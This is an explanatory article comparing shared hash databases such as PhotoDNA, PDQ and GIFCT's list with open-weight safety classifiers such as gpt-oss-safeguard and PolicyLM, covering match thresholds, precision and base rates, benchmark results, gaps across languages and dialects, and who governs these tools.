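# What shared hash databases teach about open AI safety classifiers

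## How content matching and safety classifiers work

Online platforms that let people upload pictures, videos and text have two main automatic ways of finding material that breaks their rules. The older way is matching, in which software computes a short string, called a hash, from each uploaded file and looks for it in a shared list of hashes of material that someone has already judged. The other is classification, which uses a model to judge the upload itself, whether or not anyone has seen it before. Platforms have pooled hash lists for more than fifteen years, first for images of child sexual abuse and later for terrorist content. Since 2025, AI companies and a nonprofit have been giving away safety classifiers, along with written policies that define what counts as a violation, for any platform to adopt as a starting point. How much the successes and failures of shared hash lists apply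 to these classifiers depends partly on how the two technologies work.

### The main organizations and tools

Large-scale matching began with PhotoDNA, an image-hashing technology that Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed in 2009. Facebook deployed it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016 (Douek 2020, *The Rise of Content Cartels*). Nonprofits run the databases that store the hashes. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) does this, and American companies must by law report to it any child sexual abuse material they become aware of. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 service providers, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Its British counterpart, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), finds and assesses abuse imagery and works to have it removed. The IWF began hashing images in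 2015, and its list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, 3,049,074 of images and the rest of videos, according to its *All-time hash data*. About a tenth of the list was new that year, and 54 member organizations subscribed to it.

Hash databases for terrorist content came later and met more resistance. In 2016, Douek writes, technology executives worried that "terrorist" was a far more contested label than child abuse, and that governments would make demands once a central database existed. Under pressure from European legislators, the companies still announced one by the end of that year. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the industry body that runs it, was founded in 2017. In August 2023 another industry group, the Tech Coalition, launched Lantern after a two-year pilot, according to its *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Through Lantern, companies share hashes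 and other clues to child exploitation, called signals, such as account details, web addresses and offenders' codewords. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* lists 35 participating companies and 2,047,982 signals shared through 2025.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that started at the AI summit in Paris on February 10, 2025, to build free, open-source safety tools, especially for organizations too small to build their own. Its founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) puts its initial funding at more than $27 million for four years. On October 29, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight safety classifiers whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025),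 ROOST helped test the models and opened a community for open safety models the same day.

### Exact and approximate matching

The simplest hash is a cryptographic one, such as MD5 or SHA-256. Identical files always produce the same string, and changing even one bit produces a completely different one. A match is therefore almost certainly correct, but evading detection takes very little effort. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by researchers at the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, describes how images pick up watermarks, captions and new file formats as people share them, sometimes on purpose and sometimes only because a messaging service re-encodes everything. Investigators then have to look at each altered copy that the software fails to recognize.

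A perceptual hash represents how a picture looks. For example, PDQ, which Facebook published as open source in 2019, shrinks the image by averaging neighboring areas, then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a mixture of coarse and finer patterns of light and dark. This gives a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. PDQ writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others, and the resulting 256 bits are the hash. Pictures that look alike get similar hashes. Similarity is measured by the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two hashes differ.

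A toy version with 16 bits shows what the threshold does. Suppose the first string below is on a shared list, and the second comes from a slightly altered copy that someone uploads:

```
1011 0010 1110 0101
1011 0110 1110 0001
```

The two hashes differ in two bits, the sixth and the fourteenth. The platform must choose how many bits can differ in a match.

| Threshold | Does the altered copy match? | 16-bit strings that count as a match | Chance that a random string matches |
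|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 1 | 0.0015% |
| 1 | No | 17 | 0.026% |
| 2 | Yes | 137 | 0.21% |
| 3 | Yes | 697 | 1.1% |
| 4 | Yes | 2,517 | 3.8% |

At a threshold of 0, the perceptual hash matches only identical strings. At 2, it catches the copy. Raising the threshold to 3 or 4 makes no difference for this pair, though it would catch copies with heavier alterations. As the last column shows, the number of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings that fall within the threshold of the listed one grows quickly, so more harmless pictures match by accident.

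The chance in that column is for one comparison, but a real system compares each upload with every entry on the list. At threshold 4, an upload checked against 100 random entries would produce nearly four accidental matches. The benchmark *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) plots how the expected number of false matches per query depends on the size of the registry when the error rate per pair of images is fixed. With a list as long as the IWF's, an error rate of one in ten million would mean roughly one false match for every three uploads.

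Real hashes are longer for this reason. Two unrelated images should differ in about 128 of PDQ's 256 bits, since each bit has a roughly even chance of differing. PDQ's developers suggest counting two images as a match if they differ in 30 bits or fewer. Dalins and colleagues tested that threshold on 225,887 images from closed or closing police investigations. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the images still matched their originals. After the researchers stamped an opaque police logo in the corner, which they call an extreme case, just over half no longer matched. A looser threshold would recover some of those copies but also match more unrelated images.

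The hash bits of real pictures also don't behave like coin tosses. *MONET* (2026), which describes how a large image dataset was built, shows examples of pictures that an older 64-bit method placed one bit apart. They include a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) ran several algorithms over a million photographs from Flickr and found that under one of them, 5,527 images shared a single hash. With that algorithm, even a threshold of 0 gives false matches, so the choice of algorithm matters as much as the threshold.

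### From one moderator's judgment to another platform's decision

When a moderator at a GIFCT member company judges an image to be propaganda from a terrorist group, the company first decides whether it fits GIFCT's taxonomy, the agreed list of categories that determines what the database may hold. If it does, software computes the hash, and the company adds it to the database with labels for the kind of content, the group behind it and the behavior it shows. The image and the details of the user who posted it stay with the company. GIFCT states that nobody can reconstruct the original from a hash, but its technology director, Thorley (2023), wrote in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* that this cannot *easily* be done, and mentioned signs that AI systems could reverse some algorithms.

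Later, a user of a second member platform uploads a recompressed copy. The second platform checks the upload against the database and finds that its hash falls within the threshold. The platform then knows only that the upload resembles something another company once labeled. The platform, not GIFCT, decides what to do next. It can send the image to a moderator, who may remove it, or may leave it up because it is a still in a news report and the platform's rules allow that. The moderator can also record in the database whether the label seems right, for other members to see.

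A nonprofit usually makes or confirms the first judgment that an image shows child abuse. IWF assessors grade every image by eye, a separate team checks their work, and members receive updates twice a day, according to the IWF's *Our Datasets & Services*. NCMEC's analysts review an item at least three times before its hash goes on the list they share with companies. Platforms also contribute hashes, and Google has contributed 2,643,419 to NCMEC's database, according to its *Transparency Report*.

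A platform that uses a shared hash database must decide how much weight to give judgments it did not make. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, addressed this in detail in its rules on intimate images shared without consent. Its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) separate "verified" hashes, where someone had determined that the content was abusive by the time its hash entered the database, from unverified ones. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform should review the upload. For other matches, it may remove the content immediately if it has enough confidence in the system, and otherwise should review it. In either case, human moderators should review an appropriate proportion of what the system detects. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that the measure was in use by October 2026, when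 Ofcom opened investigations under it into two adult services.

The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) recommends that people check potential matches from perceptual hashes, because different images can produce matching hashes and attackers can exploit the method. It acknowledges that this raises storage costs, since reviewers need stored images to look at. A platform that checks matches this way uses a shared list as a source of tips, but when platforms remove matches automatically, the first moderator's decision takes effect on all of them.

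### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier can assess content without an earlier copy to compare it with. In the traditional method, as OpenAI describes it, developers collect thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe under some policy, then train the model until its outputs agree with the labels. The model never receives the policy itself, so it learns whatever patterns distinguish the safe examples from the unsafe ones, which may not be the patterns the policy's writers had in mind.

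The output is typically a score, often between 0 and 1, and the platform again has to pick a threshold. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025), a study of servers on the social network Mastodon, used scores from Perspective API, Google's tool for rating toxic comments, and ran its tests with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8. A post that scored 0.6 would count as harmful in the first run and harmless in the second. Raising a score threshold flags less content, whereas raising the distance threshold in the toy example lets more content match.

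Three measures describe how well any such system performs. Recall is the share of violating items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the rule. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision and the false-positive rate have different denominators, so when violations are rare, a system can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision.

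Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 100 break a rule, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier flags 90 of the 100 violations, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 uploads, which is about 1,000. Moderators therefore face about 1,090 flags, of which only 90 are correct, so precision is about 8%. The classifier gives the right answer on 99.9% of all uploads, but a program that never flagged anything would do so on 99.99%.

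The result comes from the base rate, the proportion of uploads that break the rule. If 10,000 of the million were violations, the same classifier would make 9,000 correct flags and about 990 wrong ones, and its precision would be around 90%. Precision measured on a test set full of violations is therefore a poor guide to precision on a platform where they are rare. Two platforms can also run the same model at the same threshold and get very different precision.

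A platform can reduce wrong flags by raising the threshold, which loses some recall, or by adding a second check. OpenAI uses a second check internally for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out anything that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model then examines what they found. If a second check in the example cleared 95% of the wrong flags and kept 95% of the correct ones, about 50 wrong flags and 86 correct ones would remain. This assumes that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

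Matching produces the same kinds of error. Thorley describes cryptographic hashes as having very high precision and low recall, since they find only exact copies of a file, and perceptual hashes as giving up some precision for more recall. In both cases, recall covers only copies of listed items. A new abuse image is not on any list, so matching will miss it at any threshold. *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on child exploitation cases, calls this limit fundamental.

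### A past judgment and a new one

The main difference is that a hash records a past judgment about one item, while a classifier extends such judgments to new items, including items that no person has assessed.

Matching differs from classification even when the matching system uses a machine-learning model. Apple's NeuralHash, one of the algorithms in McKeown and Buchanan's test, computes its hashes with a trained neural network, but that network only measures how closely images resemble each other. A person decided earlier whether the listed image belonged in the database.

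Errors in a hash list are usually easier to correct than errors in a classifier. If a harmless photograph gets onto the list, someone with access to the original can check it and delete its entry without affecting the others. Ofcom's code asks platforms to take reasonable steps to get such hashes removed. An accidental match between two unrelated pictures is harder to fix, because the listed hash may be correct. When a classifier wrongly flags something, there is no single entry to delete. Its output depends on parameters learned from thousands of examples, and retraining it to fix one error can change how it classifies other content.

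gpt-oss-safeguard changes part of this. It takes a policy and a piece of content together, each time it runs, and returns a conclusion along with its reasoning. A platform that dislikes the results can rewrite the policy and try again the same afternoon, with no retraining. The way the model interprets the words of the policy still sits in the parameters, though, and every platform that downloads the same version gets the same parameters. Updates also travel differently. A correction to a central hash list can reach subscribers with the next update, while a downloaded model stays exactly as it was until the platform decides to replace it.

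## What open safety classifiers and published policies can do

Open safety classifiers differ mainly in where their rules come from. Some learn a fixed list of harms during training, while others read a policy that the platform supplies with the content. This affects what a platform can change by itself, what each check costs and how well the classifier handles rules it wasn't trained on.

### Three designs

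A fixed-taxonomy classifier learns its categories during training and afterwards needs only the content to be classified. Meta's Llama Guard family is the best-known example, and its fourth version, with 12 billion parameters, labels content as safe or unsafe. *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI agents, puts ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard in the same group. These classifiers are meant for moderating conversations with chatbots, so using one to screen forum posts goes slightly beyond its purpose. Some allow a small adjustment. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a class of controversial cases that the model's strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode treats as safe. But a platform that wants a category the developers left out has to retrain the model or use a different one.

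OpenAI made the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which have roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, by further training its general-purpose gpt-oss models. They read the policy at each use and reason in writing. OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool to reason from a policy to a judgment by rewarding it when its labels matched the judgments of human experts.

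PolicyLM-1.7B, from the moderation company Musubi, also reads the platform's policy, but it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories instead of writing text. It scores them all in one pass, so it is fast enough for live chat. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) call this kind of classifier a decision model in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, a page about an earlier, smaller version, explains how the scoring works. Software joins the category names, a line or two of rules for each and the content into a single string, with a marker before each category. The model then computes a probability at each marker.

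A small model could easily ignore the policy and judge the content alone. Zentropi makes a family of small policy-reading classifiers called CoPE, and its documentation for one of them, *CoPE-B-A4B*, describes how it trains against this. Zentropi pairs the same post with several policies that require opposite labels, so memorizing which posts are bad doesn't help.

Policy-reading models make up the vast majority of open-weight safety models released in 2026, according to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*. One of them, Mistral's Shieldstral, takes one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether a post promotes violence, and returns the probability of a yes. A few models mix designs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a model with a fast mode for standard categories and a reasoning mode for custom policies.

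### One decision by gpt-oss-safeguard

Suppose a forum for players of an online game has this policy:

> Remove posts that explain how to cheat in online matches. Posts that report a cheat to the game's developers may stay up.

A user writes: "Bug report for the developers: if you rename the aimbot to update.exe, the anti-cheat program no longer detects it." (An aimbot is a program that aims for the player.)

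The forum's software sends the policy and the post to the model in one request, which also sets the level of reasoning to low, medium or high. The model then writes out its reasoning. Here it has to work out that the post explains a way to cheat, which the first sentence of the policy covers, but is also a report to the developers, which the second sentence allows. It concludes that the post may stay. The forum can request the conclusion in a fixed format that its software can read, and then decides what to do with the post.

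Now the forum's owners change the second sentence:

> Posts that report a cheat to the game's developers may stay up if they leave out the steps.

The post includes the steps, so it now breaks the policy. A fixed-taxonomy classifier would give the same answer both times, and it probably has no category for cheating in games.

The written reasoning helps a moderator see how the model reached its conclusion. But OpenAI's technical report on the models, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given. A moderator at the forum would therefore have to check any rule the model cites against the policy's text.

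### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI compared the two models with Safety Reasoner, the original gpt-oss models and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once. OpenAI's measure, multi-policy accuracy, counts an answer as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy. The other two tests used public collections of labeled text. Their results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are high only when both are high.

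| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% in the first row is the share of items on which the model got every policy right, so its accuracy on a single policy could be much higher. If every item came with five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right about 86% of the time on each policy would get about 46% of the items entirely right. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers can't work out the accuracy on a single one.

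The further training made a large difference when the models had to handle several policies, adding almost 14 points for the 120b model, but it added only 2.5 to 4.2 points on the public sets. The 20b model did nearly as well as the 120b in the internal test and just as well on the two public sets, which matters for hardware costs. On the public sets, OpenAI used its own policies or a short prompt adapted from them, so the results are weak evidence of how the models handle a platform's rules when those differ from OpenAI's.

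OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be preferable for more complex risks. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), a benchmark of harmful content in Arabic dialects, tested other models and similarly found that trained classifiers gave better accuracy for their cost than large language models given only a few examples in the prompt. Even a simple statistical method that weighs the words in a text was competitive.

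gpt-oss-safeguard makes more sense when a platform lacks such examples, or when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has had time to collect them. The gaming forum could start using its policy on the day it wrote it.

### Unfamiliar policies

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, tested whether models can apply policies they have never seen. It used 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, with three policies written for each. The easiest policies average about 16 rules, which a model can judge one at a time. The next level adds exceptions and conditions and averages about 29 rules. The hardest policies average about 33 rules and rewrite everything in terms of made-up concepts, so knowing the usual safety categories doesn't help. The model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks.

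In one version of the researchers' test, some models read the whole policy and listed the violations. In the other, a model judged one rule at a time after being given the relevant parts of the policy.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Made-up concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, rule by rule | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
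| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, rule by rule | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, rule by rule | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

This measure is also strict. The conversations break between five and seven rules on average, and a model that misses one of them fails the item, even if its answer would have correctly told a platform whether to review the conversation. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and other models checked them. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels in the samples they reviewed.

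Even so, the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is hard to explain by the strictness of the measure alone, because GPT-5.5 was scored the same way and fell much less. When the researchers presented the rules one at a time, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b recovered to 42.3%. It could often apply an exception it was shown, but it struggled to find and combine exceptions in a long policy. Splitting up a policy of 29 rules takes 29 requests per conversation, and someone has to decide beforehand which exceptions belong to which rules.

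Exceptions caused most of the errors at the middle level for most models. A common mistake was to apply an exception because a single phrase looked relevant, while missing context that ruled it out. On the gaming forum, this mistake might lead a model to allow an advertisement for an aimbot because the seller included the words "bug report".

Models that read a written policy do better than models with a fixed taxonomy when the rules are unfamiliar. Zentropi tested both kinds on policies in seven areas, such as drugs, harassment and self-harm, that its own models had not seen in training. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b averaged an F1 score of 0.75, against 0.58 for ShieldGemma-9B and 0.52 for Llama Guard 4. Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B averaged 0.81, but the company sells access to that model and drew the test items from the same internal dataset as its training data. Scores also varied widely by subject,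 with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scoring 0.90 on sexual content and 0.54 on violence.

*SafePro* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, independently supports the comparison. With a custom policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was much better than Qwen3Guard at recognizing unsafe instructions. General-purpose models prompted to act as judges did much better than either, so a small model built for safety work is not necessarily the most accurate choice.

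None of these scores directly shows that a model follows the policy. As Ponak points out, a model can do well on a benchmark because the judgment it learned in training happens to agree with the rules, and fail where a platform's rules differ from that judgment. A better check is to change the policy while keeping the content the same, as in the forum example. Zentropi built a benchmark for this, which it calls policy steerability. *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) reports that Zentropi's newest small model scored 0.766, up from 0.634 for CoPE-B-A4B.

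PolicyLM-1B does this poorly. Baseten warns that the model decides mostly from the content, so editing one rule does not reliably change the result. If the forum added "if they leave out the steps" to its policy, the bug report might well get almost the same score as before. The larger PolicyLM-1.7B may do better, but a platform should test it with an edit like this before relying on it.

### Published policies

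Because these models read ordinary text, a platform can start from a policy someone else wrote. ROOST's model community collects what it calls policy packs, Zentropi offers seven reference policies, and OpenAI has released a set on teen safety, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

A policy that works with one model may not work as well with another. Ponak found that Shieldstral did better with detailed, explicit policies than with short ones. PolicyLM-1B needs short ones, because the policy and the content together must fit in 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words. Baseten recommends one or two lines of rules per category, with the decisive clause first. Zentropi advises customers to revise and retest their policies even when moving between models in the same family, from CoPE-A to CoPE-B.

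Two platforms that adopt the same published policy can enforce different rules if they run different models. A published policy can save a platform most of the drafting, but the platform still has to test it with the model it plans to use. Zentropi tells users to treat its reference policies as examples and adapt them.

### Other languages and dialects

OpenAI's technical report includes results in 14 languages, but the tests used exam-style knowledge questions in a chat setting. At the highest reasoning level, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI says this does not directly measure how well the model classifies content. A model that understands a language less well will probably judge posts in it less accurately, but these figures can't show by how much.

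Tests of other open classifiers show large gaps. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin (2026) tested whether five systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual safety models, could separate harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. The systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but results in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters stayed close to guessing, so the gap between languages grew.

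Sabadin also shows that measuring fairness by false positives alone, a common practice, can mislead. A system that flags hardly anything in a language it handles badly will produce few false positives there, so speakers of that language will appear to get the best treatment when the system is failing to protect them.

*SalamahBench* (2026) compared classifiers with human labels on 1,440 chatbot responses to Arabic prompts. Llama Guard 4 agreed with the human labels 65.3% of the time, and PolyGuard 59.0%. The prompts covered six varieties of Arabic, but only 22 of the responses were in a regional variety, so these figures mostly reflect trouble with standard Arabic and provide little evidence about the dialects.

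There is less evidence for less widely supported languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) used 50 harmful prompts per language and had people label the chatbot responses after they were translated into Korean. A classifier the paper calls Qwen Guard matched 100% of the human labels for Korean, 86% for Bengali and 70% for Swahili. With samples this small, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but the 30-point gap between Korean and Swahili is too large for that.

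Filters can also make more mistakes on some dialects of English. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite 4,616 image-generator prompts in each of five dialects, then compared how filters treated the originals and the rewrites. An open-source filter called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.58% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.37% of the same requests in African American English and 43.75% in Chicano English. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English.

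Kim and colleagues also changed the standard prompts by a comparable amount with random typos and found that this did not explain the difference, so the filter was reacting to features of the dialects. OpenAI's moderation service erred in the other direction, detecting 3.11 percentage points less of the harmful material in African American English and 4.60 points less in Jamaican English. A model wrote the dialect versions, so they may differ from what speakers would write, although translating them back gave nearly the same content. The study covers filters for image prompts, so its figures don't carry over directly to models that read a policy.

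Classifiers can also misjudge a speaker's intent even when they interpret every word correctly. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves without hostility. WildGuard flagged every such use as harmful, and agreement between the tested models and people was often no better than chance. A platform with a policy-reading model could add a sentence to its policy that allows reclaimed slurs, but the model would still have to recognize which uses are reclaimed.

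### Matching models to decisions

In October 2026, ROOST and Musubi published a guide to choosing among open safety models. Ponak and colleagues summarize its approach as four questions: how accurate a model is on the platform's own policy, what it costs at the platform's scale, how fast it is, and how easily the platform can steer it when the policy changes.

General benchmarks can't show how accurate a classifier will be on a particular platform, because results vary so much with the policy and the language. The platform needs its own examples, with labels it trusts. ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026) announced a workshop where participants could bring rules for one topic and three to five examples, and see how several open models handled them. A few examples can reveal that a model misapplies a rule, but measuring its error rate takes hundreds.

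The cost of each decision depends on the size of the model and how much text it generates. A reasoning model may generate hundreds of tokens before giving a decision, while a decision model generates none. Both also affect speed. Platforms have long used fixed classifiers for live chat because a model that generates text takes seconds per check, and by then other users have read the message. PolicyLM is meant to let platforms apply their own rules to live chat instead.

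The guide also covers routing, or sending different content to different models, and discusses when a single model is the better choice. ROOST recommends the same two-stage check that OpenAI uses internally, with fast classifiers or hash matching as the first pass. Suppose a chat service handles a million messages a day and a reasoning model takes five seconds to check each one. If each copy of the model handles one message at a time, checking every message would take 58 copies running constantly. If a small model first picks out the 2% of messages that look suspicious, two copies are enough. But messages the small model misses never reach the reasoning model, so the first threshold should be low enough to send doubtful cases on.

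A platform should set its threshold for flagging content using a sample of its own traffic, and check it again after switching models. Zentropi notes that no calibration suits every platform, because each has a different mix of content. A score of 0.5 may not be a suitable threshold. With a custom policy, PolicyLM-1B by default flags anything that scores above 0.115, and a stricter setting for reducing false alarms starts at 0.435.

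The response to a flag should depend on the error rate and the stakes. Baseten recommends sending PolicyLM-1B's flags to review and keeping a person or a stronger model involved in decisions such as bans and takedowns. A game operator might filter insults in a lobby automatically, since wrongly hiding a message does the sender little harm, but have a moderator review each case before closing an account.

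### What a platform inherits and what it can set

With any of these models, a platform inherits some things from the developer and sets others itself.

| | Fixed-taxonomy classifier | gpt-oss-safeguard | PolicyLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited |
| How it reads language and context | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited |
| Rules | Inherited | Set by the platform | Set by the platform |
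| Strictness | A threshold or mode, if the model offers one | The wording of the policy | A threshold for the scores |
| Action after a flag | Set by the platform | Set by the platform | Set by the platform |

Policy-reading models let a platform supply its own rules, which helps when they differ from the developer's. But how the model interprets content still depends on its training. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, one trained classifier scored 0.92 on Egyptian Arabic and 0.69 on Moroccan Arabic, even though it had enough Moroccan training examples. The paper suggests that the underlying language model was pretrained on too little North African Arabic. If a policy-reading model has the same weakness, a platform in Morocco can write an excellent policy and still get poor results.

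The platform may also have no way to find out what its model learned except by testing it. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* points out that OpenAI released the safeguard models but not the policies and examples that guide its own safety systems. Where a policy is vague, the model's decisions depend on what it learned.

Open weights let a platform change what it inherits from a classifier by retraining it. Kim and colleagues retrained the type of filter that had over-flagged dialects, using the same amount of training data but giving each variety of English an equal share. This removed the gap between dialects. They consider such balanced data practically infeasible to collect for many marginalized dialects. However, most of the improvement came from showing the model each dialect equally often during training, which a platform can do even with relatively few examples.

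## Who controls a shared database or model

A platform can use a shared tool without having any say in what the tool catches. Control over such a tool consists of at least five powers: to admit members, add entries, remove entries, set the categories and pay for the work. One organization rarely holds all five. A classifier has no entries, so the powers to add and remove them must be redefined before the two kinds of tool can be compared.

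| Power | In a hash database | In an open safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| To admit members | Deciding which platforms may use the list | Deciding who may download the model |
| To add entries | Submitting hashes | Choosing the examples the model learns from |
| To set the categories | Writing the taxonomy | Writing the policy, or fixing the categories in training |
| To remove entries | Deleting a hash | Retraining the model or withdrawing a version |
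| To pay | Funding staff and servers | Funding the training and the organization that distributes the model |

### How GIFCT divides the powers

GIFCT's member companies have the power to add hashes to its database, and GIFCT never receives the original content. According to GIFCT's 2024 annual report, the database contained about 2.3 million hashes at the end of that year, representing roughly 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 texts from PDFs. That is more than five hashes per item, presumably because altered copies and different algorithms produce separate hashes.

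GIFCT's staff have more influence during a crisis. When an attacker livestreams a killing, for example, GIFCT can activate a protocol under which members hash the footage and give it a label for that attack. About 13% of the hashes in the database had such a label at the end of 2024. The 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, and a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, accounted for 71% of these labeled hashes.

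GIFCT also publishes the taxonomy, after consulting members, governments and researchers. It has widened the categories several times since the early years, when they covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list. Members don't have to use one definition of terrorism on their own platforms.

The company that submitted a hash usually decides whether to remove it, though other members can record that they disagree. One reason GIFCT gives for removals is that the company no longer has the original content because its retention period has run out. After that, neither the company nor GIFCT can recheck the company's decision.

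To join GIFCT, a platform must meet six criteria. It must prohibit terrorist and violent extremist activity in its public rules, have a way to act on reports and appeals, and publish regular transparency reports. It must also commit publicly to the UN's principles on business and human rights, want to explore new technical solutions, and support civil society groups that challenge extremism. Members that want to use the database then sign an information-sharing agreement and follow a code of conduct. According to GIFCT's report, 24 of its 33 members had connected to the database or were doing so.

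For years GIFCT funded Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative, to coach membership applicants and review them independently. In 2025 GIFCT took over the whole membership process, so an outside reviewer no longer vets applicants.

GIFCT's membership has grown from four founding companies to 22 members in 2022 and 33 at the end of 2024. Seven more platforms joined in 2025, a record for one year: Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype. In *2025* (2025), GIFCT's executive director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, puts the total at nearly 40 companies. The count can make the membership look broader than it is, because GIFCT has counted platforms with the same owner separately. The 2022 list included Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, all owned by Meta.

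TikTok may have had to wait for reasons outside the published criteria. According to *Inside the Decline of GIFCT*, an article in the newsletter The Final Boss, GIFCT had earlier rejected TikTok even though the company had completed the required training and addressed concerns about its ties to China. The article is weak evidence because it also reports that X, formerly Twitter, left GIFCT, while GIFCT's report for 2024 still lists X among the platforms connected to the database.

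### GIFCT's board, advisers and money

Twitter, now X, was one of GIFCT's four founders, but it lost its place in the group's leadership. After Elon Musk bought the company, some members thought its seat on the Operating Board undermined GIFCT's credibility because the Palestinian militant group Hamas was posting on X, according to a Sunday Times report summarized in BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility*. In 2024 the board consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube.

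The board changed GIFCT's bylaws that summer to let other companies join it. Members now elect up to two each year, and they chose Discord and Twitch for 2026, according to GIFCT's *Governance*. Meta chairs the board this year. The three remaining founders keep their seats without election, so if the board decides by majority, they can outvote the elected members when all three agree.

Outsiders advise GIFCT's board through the Independent Advisory Committee, whose members represent civil society, governments and international bodies. The committee guides the board, including through an annual report on GIFCT's priorities and past performance, according to GIFCT's *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026). The board does not have to follow its advice. Under an earlier structure, described in GIFCT's *Who We Are*, the committee's chair sat on the board without a vote. The governments of Japan, New Zealand,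 the United Kingdom and the United States had seats on the committee then, so they could argue for what they wanted but had no formal power to impose it.

GIFCT depends on money from its members, who contributed $3,207,500 in 2024. It spent $3,305,731 that year, of which only $183,753 went directly to the hash database and incident response combined. GIFCT suggests a contribution based on each company's revenue, and its top tier starts at $750,000. At most four companies can have given that much in 2024. If the three founders on the board all did, they supplied at least 70% of the income.

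A company can therefore have a lot of power over some decisions about the database and very little over others. A small member can add a hash that 20 other platforms will check uploads against, but it has one vote in the election for two of the five board seats. Meta and Microsoft help set GIFCT's strategy and probably fund much of the organization, but they can't make a small member act on a match.

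### The 2022 transfer and the human rights assessment

Until 2022, one member, Meta, had even more control because it managed the database. This arrangement dated from GIFCT's time as a consortium of companies and lasted for about two years after GIFCT became an independent nonprofit. GIFCT (2022) announced in its transparency report for 2022 that it had taken over management and oversight.

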